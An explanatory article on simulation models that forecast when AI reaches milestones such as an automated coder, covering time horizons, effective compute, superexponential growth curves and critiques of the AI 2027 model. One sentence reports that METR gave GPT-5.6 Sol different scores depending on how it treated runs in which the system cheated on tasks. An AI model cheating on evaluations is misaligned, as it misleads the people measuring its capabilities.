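# Milestone-path models of AI progress: how they are built and where their outputs mislead

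## What is a milestone-path model of AI progress?

A milestone-path model of AI progress is a computer simulation that forecasts when AI systems will reach each in a series of defined levels of capability. The series might start with an AI that can do all of a company's programming, continue with one that can do all of its AI research, and end with one that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. A modeller runs the simulation many times with different inputs. Each run produces a simulated history, and the modeller counts how many of these histories reach a given level by 2028, 2030 or 2040.

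The main recent examples are the two models behind AI 2027, a forecast scenario from April 2025; their successor, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025); and the much smaller model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI systems can do.

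### The four parts

A modeller first defines milestones, which are levels of capability specified precisely enough that a simulation can record the date an AI system reaches each one. One milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a company building advanced AI.

A milestone-path model also includes trends, which describe how the inputs and results of AI research grow over time. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, assumes that computing power ("compute") grows 2.6-fold a year and human research labour doubles each year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly.

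Effective compute is the amount of compute used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. It puts gains from bigger data centres and better algorithms on a single scale. For example, a company that trains with ten times the compute, using methods that get three times as much out of each operation, has raised its effective compute thirtyfold.

METR introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from an 80 percent time horizon of 15 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, meaning that the system succeeded about four times in five on tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself takes.

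Rules then link the trends to the milestones. One rule might set how long a time horizon an AI needs before it counts as an Automated Coder. Another might set how much faster research goes once AI systems do half of it. This second kind of rule creates a feedback loop, because faster research produces better AI systems, which speed up research again. The loop is a large part of why these models are interesting and why they are hard to build.

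The last part is sampling paths. Nobody knows the right values for the rules and trends, so the modeller gives each uncertain parameter a range, weighting some values more than others. Kwa assumes that AI could do between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026. The computer draws one value from each range, runs the rules forward year by year and records the date of each milestone the simulated world reaches. The resulting history is called a path, or run. Repeating this with new draws and counting the results is called Monte Carlo simulation. Kwa's model draws 8 parameters, and his graphs show 40 paths. By his count, the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters.

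The ranges are mostly opinion. Kwa calls the assumptions behind his parameters "basically educated guesses", and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values are based on data and the rest on intuition. So if 30 percent of runs reach a milestone by 2030, someone who accepts the model's rules and ranges should give the milestone a 30 percent chance of arriving by then. Forecasters who do not fully accept their own rules adjust the output by hand and publish the result separately as an "all-things-considered" forecast.

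### Reading a spread of dates

Suppose a modeller runs a model 20 times and records the year in which the milestone arrives in each run. It arrives in year 1 in two runs, year 2 in five, year 3 in four, year 4 in three and year 5 in two. In the other four runs, it arrives later, in years 7, 9, 14 and 30.

The shares of coins at the marks form a probability distribution, which shows how the total chance of 100 percent is divided among the years. This distribution is skewed right, with many coins near the start and a long, thin tail of late dates. Forecasts of arrival times tend to have this shape because a milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today but can arrive almost arbitrarily late.

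The mode is the year with the tallest pile, year 2, although that pile holds only a quarter of the coins. The median is the date by which half the runs have arrived, here year 3. The mean is the sum of all 20 dates divided by 20, or 5.3 years, which is later than 16 of the 20 coins. Moving the last coin from year 30 to year 60 would raise the mean to 6.8 and leave the median and mode unchanged. In a right-skewed distribution, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean.

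Percentiles extend the idea of the median to other shares of runs. The 10th percentile is the date by which 10 percent of runs have reached the milestone (year 1), and the 90th is the date by which 90 percent have (year 9). Forecasters in this field often report the range between them as an "80 percent confidence interval". A cumulative curve shows the share of runs that have reached the milestone by each date: 10 percent by year 1, 35 by year 2, 55 by year 3, 70 by year 4, and 80 by year 5, then rising slowly to 100 percent at year 30. If some runs stop before reaching the milestone, the curve levels off below 100 percent. The mean then can't be computed, but the median still can as long as more than half the runs reach the milestone.

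### The three-gap example

A full model has too many parts to show how chains of dates behave, so this section uses a toy model with three milestones, A, B and C, which AI systems must reach in that order. The gaps from today to A, from A to B, and from B to C each follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2 years and a log-scale spread of 0.8.

A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve. It can never fall below zero, it has a right skew, and it is as likely to exceed double its median as to fall short of half. To draw a gap, the computer picks a number *z* from the standard bell curve (centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1) and calculates

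gap = 2 × e^(0.8*z*) years.

Moving one standard deviation from the median therefore means multiplying or dividing it by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Roughly two thirds of gaps last between 0.9 and 4.5 years, and 80 percent last between 0.7 and 5.6 years. In the basic version, the computer draws the three gaps independently, so a slow first gap does not affect the second.

In one example run, the computer draws −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which give gaps of 1.3, 3.0 and 4.5 years. The path is just the three resulting dates, which are 1.3 years from now for A, 4.3 for B and 8.8 for C.

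The example simplifies a method used in real forecasts. Lifland and Jurkovic start one of their two calculations from the date when AI systems max out RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. They then list the gaps that remain between that point and a "superhuman coder", including handling large codebases and working without ready-made feedback. Each milestone is defined as strictly harder than the one before, so the gaps must follow in sequence. They model most of the gaps as lognormal, and a spread of 0.8 is at the low end of their estimates. Lifland gives the gap for managing several linked projects a median of 1.4 months and an 80 percent interval of 0.5 to 4 months, a log-scale spread of about 0.8. His interval for complex codebases runs from 0.5 to 18 months around a median of 3, a spread of about 1.4.

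Lifland and Jurkovic also include two things the toy version lacks. They draw the gaps with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one of these skills proves hard to reach, the others probably will too. They also shorten the later gaps to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

### Surveys, trend lines and scenarios

Other methods also produce years for advanced AI, and those years do not all mean the same thing.

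In an expert survey, researchers ask specialists for a date or a probability and report the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These answers are 69 years apart, although the two targets sound similar. A respondent's date doesn't show which steps the respondent had in mind, and readers can't change an assumption, such as how fast compute grows, to see how the date would change. A simulation lets them do this. It still relies on judgement, but the judgement is in the parameter ranges, which critics can examine and dispute one by one.

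A plain trend line needs one growth rate and one threshold. The AI Futures Project gives an example that it takes only half seriously. In late 2025, the revenue of frontier AI companies was around $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. METR's own early extrapolation of the time horizon also assumed steady exponential growth over calendar time. Such a line leaves out shortages of chips or investors, which could bend it down, and AI-assisted research, which could bend it up. It also leaves out the possibility that doublings of the time horizon get easier as tasks get longer. A milestone-path model usually contains such a trend line and adds rules for when and how it bends. Each added rule requires more numbers.

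A written forecast scenario tells one history in detail. Kokotajlo and four co-writers wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing to an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they presented the result as "one of many possible futures". The story includes details that no simulation in this family contains, such as a fictional leading company called OpenBrain and a Chinese plan to steal its model, but it does not give a spread of possible outcomes.

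The same team's simulation of the last stage shows how much information a range of dates adds to a single date. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from the scenario's date for a superhuman coder, March 2027, and simulates the time from there to superintelligence, assuming no further growth in training compute. In the scenario's "race" ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. The simulation's median was April 2028, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In November 2025 the writers added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (broadly, an AI that can do almost everything people can), and that their medians had been somewhat later.

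A recommended scenario can read much like a forecast, but it describes what should happen, not what is likely to. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what they think governments should do. They explicitly call it a recommendation and not a prediction, though they consider it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The 13-year gap between the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* therefore doesn't mean that their forecast moved by 13 years.

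### Where the models came from

The earliest precursors of these models forecast the arrival of human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their forecasts on how many operations per second a brain performs. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much compute it would take to *train* a system comparable to the brain. She used a measure of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. The median forecast in her "biological anchors" report was about 2050.

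Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's way of setting the requirement and added the feedback loop. As the AI Futures Project describes it, Davidson split AI software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute separates an AI that can do 20 percent of them from one that can do all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, software becomes more efficient, and effective compute rises further. GATE, which the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, combined a similar account of automation with a model of the whole economy, so that growth outside the AI industry feeds back into AI progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that no outsiders have systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's or Davidson's model. Their review also warrants some care, because language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed,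 checked and revised it.

Davidson inspired many of the modelling choices in the AI 2027 models of April 2025, according to the team's later *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The team extrapolated from AI systems' test scores, whereas the older models estimated how much compute would match a human brain. One AI 2027 model covered the period from the present to the superhuman coder, using two separate methods: extending the time-horizon trend and working through a chain of gaps after RE-Bench. The other covered the period from the superhuman coder to superintelligence.

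In December 2025 the AI Futures Project merged the two into the AI Futures Model, which uses a single set of formulas to cover the automation of coding, then the automation of "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), then the improvement of AI by AI alone. Kwa's version at METR followed in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. He found the larger model hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon, which he considers poorly defined, so he dropped the time horizon. He also left out research taste as a separate skill. His model tracks one rising quantity, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. That fraction never reaches 100 percent under his rules, and his main milestone is the point at which it passes 99 percent.

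## How does a model decide that a milestone has been reached?

A simulation tracks a few quantities that rise over simulated time, and a milestone counts as reached when one of them passes a threshold set by the modeller. Kwa's threshold, for example, is 99 percent of AI research tasks. In the AI Futures Model, the quantity is effective compute. The modeller estimates how much an Automated Coder would require, and each run records the date when the leading company passes that amount.

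The modeller therefore has to define the milestone in words and then convert the definition into a number on the scale, a step that involves most of the guesswork.

### The ladder of milestones

The AI Futures Model has five main milestones, starting with the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project defines the AC with a thought experiment in which a company building advanced AI today dismisses all its human coders and gives 5 percent of its compute to an AI system. The system is an AC if the company's work then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes the same milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

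The superhuman coder of the AI 2027 models was a much more demanding milestone than the AC. It had to match what the company's coding staff could do if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and existed in 30 copies. For a staff of 100, that means 3,000 coders of the best one's ability, all working at 30 times normal speed. An AC only has to match the original 100, so dates for the two milestones are not comparable.

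A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the company's AI research without people. It must qualify as an AC and, using 1 percent of the company's compute, match the research taste of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the company's best. The AC is allowed more compute because companies now spend more human labour on coding than on choosing experiments.

The Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) exceeds the company's top researcher by twice as much as the top researcher exceeds the median one. To give "twice as much" a meaning, the AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited supply of researchers like the company's own, finds the percentile at which the AI would rank among them, and converts that percentile into a number of standard deviations, *s*, on the bell curve. An AI is a SIAR when

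s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × [s(top) − s(median)].

A SIAR is three times as far above the median researcher as the top researcher is. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, the SIAR is 9.3 standard deviations above it, a level that roughly one researcher in 10²⁰ would reach. No group of people is large enough to show what that level of skill looks like.

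The last two milestones concern general ability. A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading specialists in almost every kind of mental work. It qualifies if it could fully automate 95 percent of remote-work jobs in the United States when placed in today's world with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10 percent of these jobs with half of the country's AI-relevant compute, but it need not do them all at once. An Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) must do the same jobs and exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. Professions differ in size and in how they select people, so the median used is what it would be if everyone who took the SAT (the American college entrance test) had trained for the job.

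Only the AC has a direct link to measurements. For the SAR and SIAR, the model needs a scale of research taste, but the AI Futures Project had no benchmark for it. The team estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. Kokotajlo admitted that in practice the team picks a time horizon and guesses how skilled an AI with that horizon would be at selecting experiments. For TED-AI and ASI, the model translates research ability into general ability, a translation the team calls "very rough". A simulated date for ASI therefore includes any error in the AC date plus the errors from these conversions.

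### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI Futures Model originally used METR's time horizons to set the AC threshold. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures these horizons using 170 tasks. The shortest are single steps, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for simulating trades run 30 times faster, and the longest tasks take 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience as they attempted most of the tasks, and estimated the times for 21 tasks themselves. AI agents then tried each task about eight times.

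For each AI, the researchers fitted a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the geometric mean time of the people who succeeded, *h* is the AI's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. For an 80 percent chance of success, ln h − ln t must equal 1.39/β. In METR's data, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, so an AI with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would have an 80 percent horizon of around two hours.

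The researchers trust the slope of the trend more than any single value on it. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are easy for AI, every system's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. This error matters little for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it makes the predicted date of a milestone too early, because the milestone is set at a particular horizon length.

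One such error comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and the AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. The staff an AC would replace know their own code, so their times are probably closer to the maintainers'. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which would take 9 to 17 months at the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo adopted as his median estimate in April 2026.

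Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time people need for a task goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in step with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past growth in time horizons thus came from this easier range, which leading systems have already passed.

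Witkin's *Against the METR graph* rejects the measure almost entirely. It argues that the people who set the human times were a small and biased sample, and that the tasks are too artificial to show whether AI could replace knowledge workers. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge these task limits. They also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This result supports using the trend's slope but leaves Witkin's doubts about its level mostly unanswered.

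### Placing the threshold by time horizon

The AI Futures Project restates METR's trend in effective compute, extends it until the horizon reaches a required length, and uses the effective compute at that point as the threshold. The required length is a guess. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether an AC would need an 80 percent horizon of one month or one of 100 years. Those lengths are log₂(1,200), or about 10.2, doublings apart, which is almost three and a half years at a constant doubling time of four months.

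Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the method has "huge weaknesses". They doubt whether any finite horizon corresponds to an AC. They also point out that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the growth of time horizons is, that is, how much less effective compute each doubling takes than the one before, and that this disagreement can produce vastly different forecasts.

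Kokotajlo had changed his own requirement in April. His median had been an 80 percent horizon of three years, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower it to one year. The effect at a constant four-month doubling time is easy to work out:

log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings

1.6 × 4 months ≈ 6 months

The AC arrives half a year sooner in this calculation, with no change in the measured trend. If growth is superexponential, the arrival date moves by less, because the doublings no longer required are the last and fastest ones.

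### Where the measurement runs out

The modeller also needs to know how long the time horizon is today, and in 2026 METR began to run out of tasks hard enough to measure it. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 AI systems. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. By early March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

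Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the suite contains few very long tasks and that the human times for those tasks are more often guesses. The best AI systems also succeed at so much of the suite that it hardly distinguishes between them. METR has since said that values above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol three very different values, depending on how it scored the runs in which the system cheated.

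In December 2025, Kokotajlo feared that METR would basically have given up measuring horizons by 2027, because the cost of building tasks and timing people on them rises exponentially with the length of the tasks. METR has instead extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's latest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The extension lets forecasters track longer horizons, but estimated human times are one of the weaknesses that Cotra described in the old suite.

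Benchmark horizons may also overstate what AI can do in a company. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from the same month, draws on OpenAI's data about its own use of AI. On real work at OpenAI, the 80 percent horizon was far shorter than METR's trend or AI 2027 would suggest, and it grew much more slowly from June to October. The critique has little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable detail. If the OpenAI figures are typical, a modeller who uses METR's measurements should require a longer horizon for the AC to compensate.

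### Placing the threshold by coding uplift

The August update added two ways of placing the AC threshold that do not depend on time horizons. Lifland and colleagues prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the excess over 1 is AI's contribution.

Their simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

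log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. The exact threshold matters less than with time horizons. In the median case, the full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 at the AC. Kokotajlo lowered this because companies can use AI on coding tasks less efficiently than they use people, which the model leaves out. Using 32 instead would delay the AC by less than four months.

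Today's uplift matters much more, and the evidence conflicts. A METR study found that AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey inside Anthropic, the average answer was a factor of 4. The table changes only the starting value and keeps Kokotajlo's doubling time and threshold.

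| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings needed | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 2.7 | Autumn 2027 |

The doubling time comes largely from the same kind of survey. Anthropic employees' estimates of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months because the last estimate was for Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly to defer to colleagues who think growth is slower. The team accepts that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that the doubling time would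 still be about right unless that bias grew over time.

METR has since looked at similar answers from staff at Anthropic, where its evaluators worked from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in October, employees answering informal polls said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. It estimated that Anthropic's AI systems were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This estimate measures overall progress, so it cannot replace coding uplift in the calculation above. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he wanted a high-quality study of coding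 uplift every six months, but the forecasters still rely on staff surveys for much of the trend.

### Placing the threshold by revenue

The August update's other new method uses AI companies' revenue, which requires neither a task suite nor a staff survey. In December 2025, alongside its extrapolation to $100 trillion a year, the AI Futures Project had objected that revenue trends change all the time and that every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would correspond to a given level of capability.

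The choice of revenue threshold has a large effect on the forecast date. At growth of 4.1-fold a year, revenue takes about 20 months to rise tenfold, so a threshold of $10 trillion would be reached about 20 months before one of $100 trillion. The growth rate depends on which companies the modeller counts. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's revenue had passed $10 billion and was still growing tenfold a year. At that rate, the gap would be 12 months.

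Each of the three forecasters assigns his own weights to the horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and the model uses those weights to combine them. The three methods gave quite similar dates for the AC, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods, and Kokotajlo's uplift of 20 is an adjusted output of the full model.

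### Beyond the Automated Coder

By November 2026 the forecasters were concentrating on the SAR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They used several simple extrapolations to estimate when it will be reached. One extends the recent rise in estimated research taste in a straight line, another uses employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and a third uses the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation. The dates run from July 2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters caution that the self-reports may be too optimistic. They also think some of the dates may be too late, because simple extrapolations leave out the further speed-up from automating more research.

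None of these methods tests research taste directly. METR's November evaluations came somewhat closer by including tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one task, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, AI systems scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Two tasks are too few to set a threshold, but designing a useful evaluation is close to the work a SAR would have to do, and the systems METR tested could not yet do it.

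## How does a capability trend become a calendar date?

Once a modeller has chosen a threshold, they can get a date by counting the doublings needed to reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that the best AI system has a time horizon of 2 hours today and that a milestone requires 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The horizon has to grow a thousandfold, which takes log₂(1,000), or about 10, doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, the milestone arrives in about 40 months.

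That calculation assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each is 10 percent shorter, the first takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.2, and the tenth ends after about 26 months. If each is 10 percent longer (subexponential growth), the tenth ends after about 64 months. The general formula is the sum of a geometric series:

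T(n) = t₁ + t₁d + t₁d² + … + t₁dⁿ⁻¹ = t₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Here T(n) is the time that *n* doublings take, t₁ is the length of the first one, and *d* is the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. When *d* equals 1, the total is simply *n* times t₁. When *d* is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total never exceeds t₁/(1 − d). With a first doubling of 4 months and *d* = 0.9, this limit is 40 months, and the curve passes every finite horizon before then. (The exponential answer was also 40 months, but only because of the numbers chosen here.)

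| Each doubling takes | 10 doublings (2,000 hours) | 20 doublings (2 million hours) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent less time (*d* = 0.9) | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| The same time (*d* = 1) | 40 months | 80 months | None |
| 10 percent more time (*d* = 1.1) | 64 months | 229 months | None |

Raising the threshold a thousandfold adds only 9 months if *d* is 0.9, but more than 13 years if *d* is 1.1. A forecaster who believes in superexponential growth can therefore be quite unsure about the threshold and still give a fairly narrow range of dates.

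### Is the growth of time horizons superexponential?

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland's main argument that time horizons grow faster than exponentially relies on the fact that METR measures tasks by how long they take people. On that measure, an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If some finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon must reach infinity by that point, and an exponential curve would still be finite there.

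He tries the idea on an easier case, human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal. Suppose a person has a 2 percent chance of finishing a task on one attempt. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, finishes it with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. That is high enough for an 80 percent horizon at any task length where the chance per attempt is still 2 percent.

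Lifland also argues that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do. Going from 1-minute to 2-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, which are the same skills whatever the project. An AI that improves at these skills improves at many long tasks at once, so later doublings should need less progress.

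The most detailed objections come from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who doubts that long tasks get easier in this way. An amateur following tutorials can do many week-long programming jobs, but a year-long one takes someone with years of experience. An AI also has far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from. The physicist thinks an infinite horizon makes little sense, because a person with an enormous amount of time could accomplish a great deal.

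If horizons are relative to people, Lifland's argument from infinity is a good argument about where the curve ends up, but it doesn't give a value for *d* or show when the acceleration starts. Lifland thinks the acceleration becomes substantial somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months. He also estimated how hard different doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied for the model, and found that a constant *d* makes growth too fast at short horizons. He kept *d* constant because he found no better function that was equally simple.

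Recent measurements don't establish whether growth is superexponential. METR's first report found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, half the 7 months it found for the whole period since 2019. As titotal points out, that could be the start of a superexponential curve, a move to a faster exponential, or a temporary boost from a new training method. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that the speed-up is only weak evidence for superexponential growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A one-time change of method fits that pattern at least as well as doubling times that keep getting shorter.

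Kokotajlo gave a similar reason for caution in the AI Futures Project's account of its December 2025 model. Companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in 2024, and they couldn't keep increasing it at that pace once it took up most of their training compute. He still preferred a superexponential curve, on theoretical grounds. Switching to a pure exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delayed his Automated Coder (AC) date by five years, to 2034. An exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

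### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

The time-horizon version of the AI 2027 model used the geometric series with a first doubling of 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9. Lifland gave this superexponential case 45 percent of the weight. The original write-up described the curve only in words, and titotal turned the description into an equation for the horizon H after *t* months. In the notation used above, it is

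H(t) = H₀ × 2ⁿ, with n = ln(1 − (1 − d)t / t₁) / ln d

where H₀ is the starting horizon and *n* is the number of doublings completed by time *t*. At 45 months, t₁/(1 − d), the horizon becomes infinite. After that the equation gives complex numbers, which make no sense as lengths of time. The simulation avoids this by stopping at its threshold, and titotal accepts that such a curve could still be a fair approximation over a short period. The complaint is that nobody had shown that it was.

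The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula for the limit, so it has oddly little effect on the date. When a Reddit user lowered it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave 2035 as the median date for a superhuman coder, and the distribution peaked in mid-2026.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures team replies that a user who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. They argue that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are, so the whole curve should shift to the right. In the illustration at the start of this section, lowering the starting horizon from 2 hours to 2 seconds while keeping the first doubling at 4 months delays the milestone by only 10 months. If the curve shifts instead, the first doubling takes almost 14 months, because the doubling time has to shrink to 4 months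 by the time the horizon reaches 2 hours, and the milestone takes more than 10 years.

The reply deals with the nanosecond test, although users of the published simulation had to change both inputs themselves. The result still depends on t₁ and *d*. The April 2025 model fixed *d* at 0.9, and the team added a range only in a later version.

The poor fit to past data was a more damaging problem. The AI 2027 simulation multiplied the pace of research by a factor that rose as AI systems improved, where 1 means no help from AI. When titotal ran the simulation backwards, the factor fell to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI systems were slowing research down. The superexponential curve was also far from METR's earlier measurements.

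The team traced much of this to a bug. Their median estimates were a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the superhuman coder, and the code interpolated between those two numbers on a log scale. Halfway there, the factor was therefore √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate the *excess* over 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The intended version can never fall below 1, however far back it runs. Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder about 9 months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit past horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. The team admits the good fit was largely luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

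Even a good fit would have proved little. To make this point, titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but when extended to 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The team agreed with this part of the critique. There are too few measurements to decide between the curves, so the choice depends on arguments like Lifland's.

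The team also conceded that their reasoning about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped when they published, although on reflection they would have given such growth more weight than 45 percent. Lifland withdrew an argument based on companies releasing their models sooner after training than they used to. Titotal had noted that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. The team admitted that a widely shared graph of AI 2027's predicted horizons hadn't come from the model. They had drawn a simplified curve in which each doubling was supposed to be 15 percent easier, and their code for drawing it contained another bug.

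Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the team made corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of its own. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent, which the team points out is still a serious possibility. The corrections involved no new evidence about AI.

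### From time horizons to effective compute

The AI Futures Model still uses the geometric series, but it measures each doubling in effective compute instead of months. To make the conversion, the forecasters simulate how effective compute would have grown with human researchers alone. They then pair each AI system's time horizon with the amount of effective compute at its release date. If the next doubling requires τ factors of ten of effective compute, the one after it requires τ*d*, and the AC threshold is

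log₁₀(E_AC / E_now) = τ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

E_now is effective compute today, E_AC is the amount an AC requires, and *n* is the number of doublings between today's horizon and the required one. The median estimate for *d* is 0.92, but the model permits other values, including values of 1 or more.

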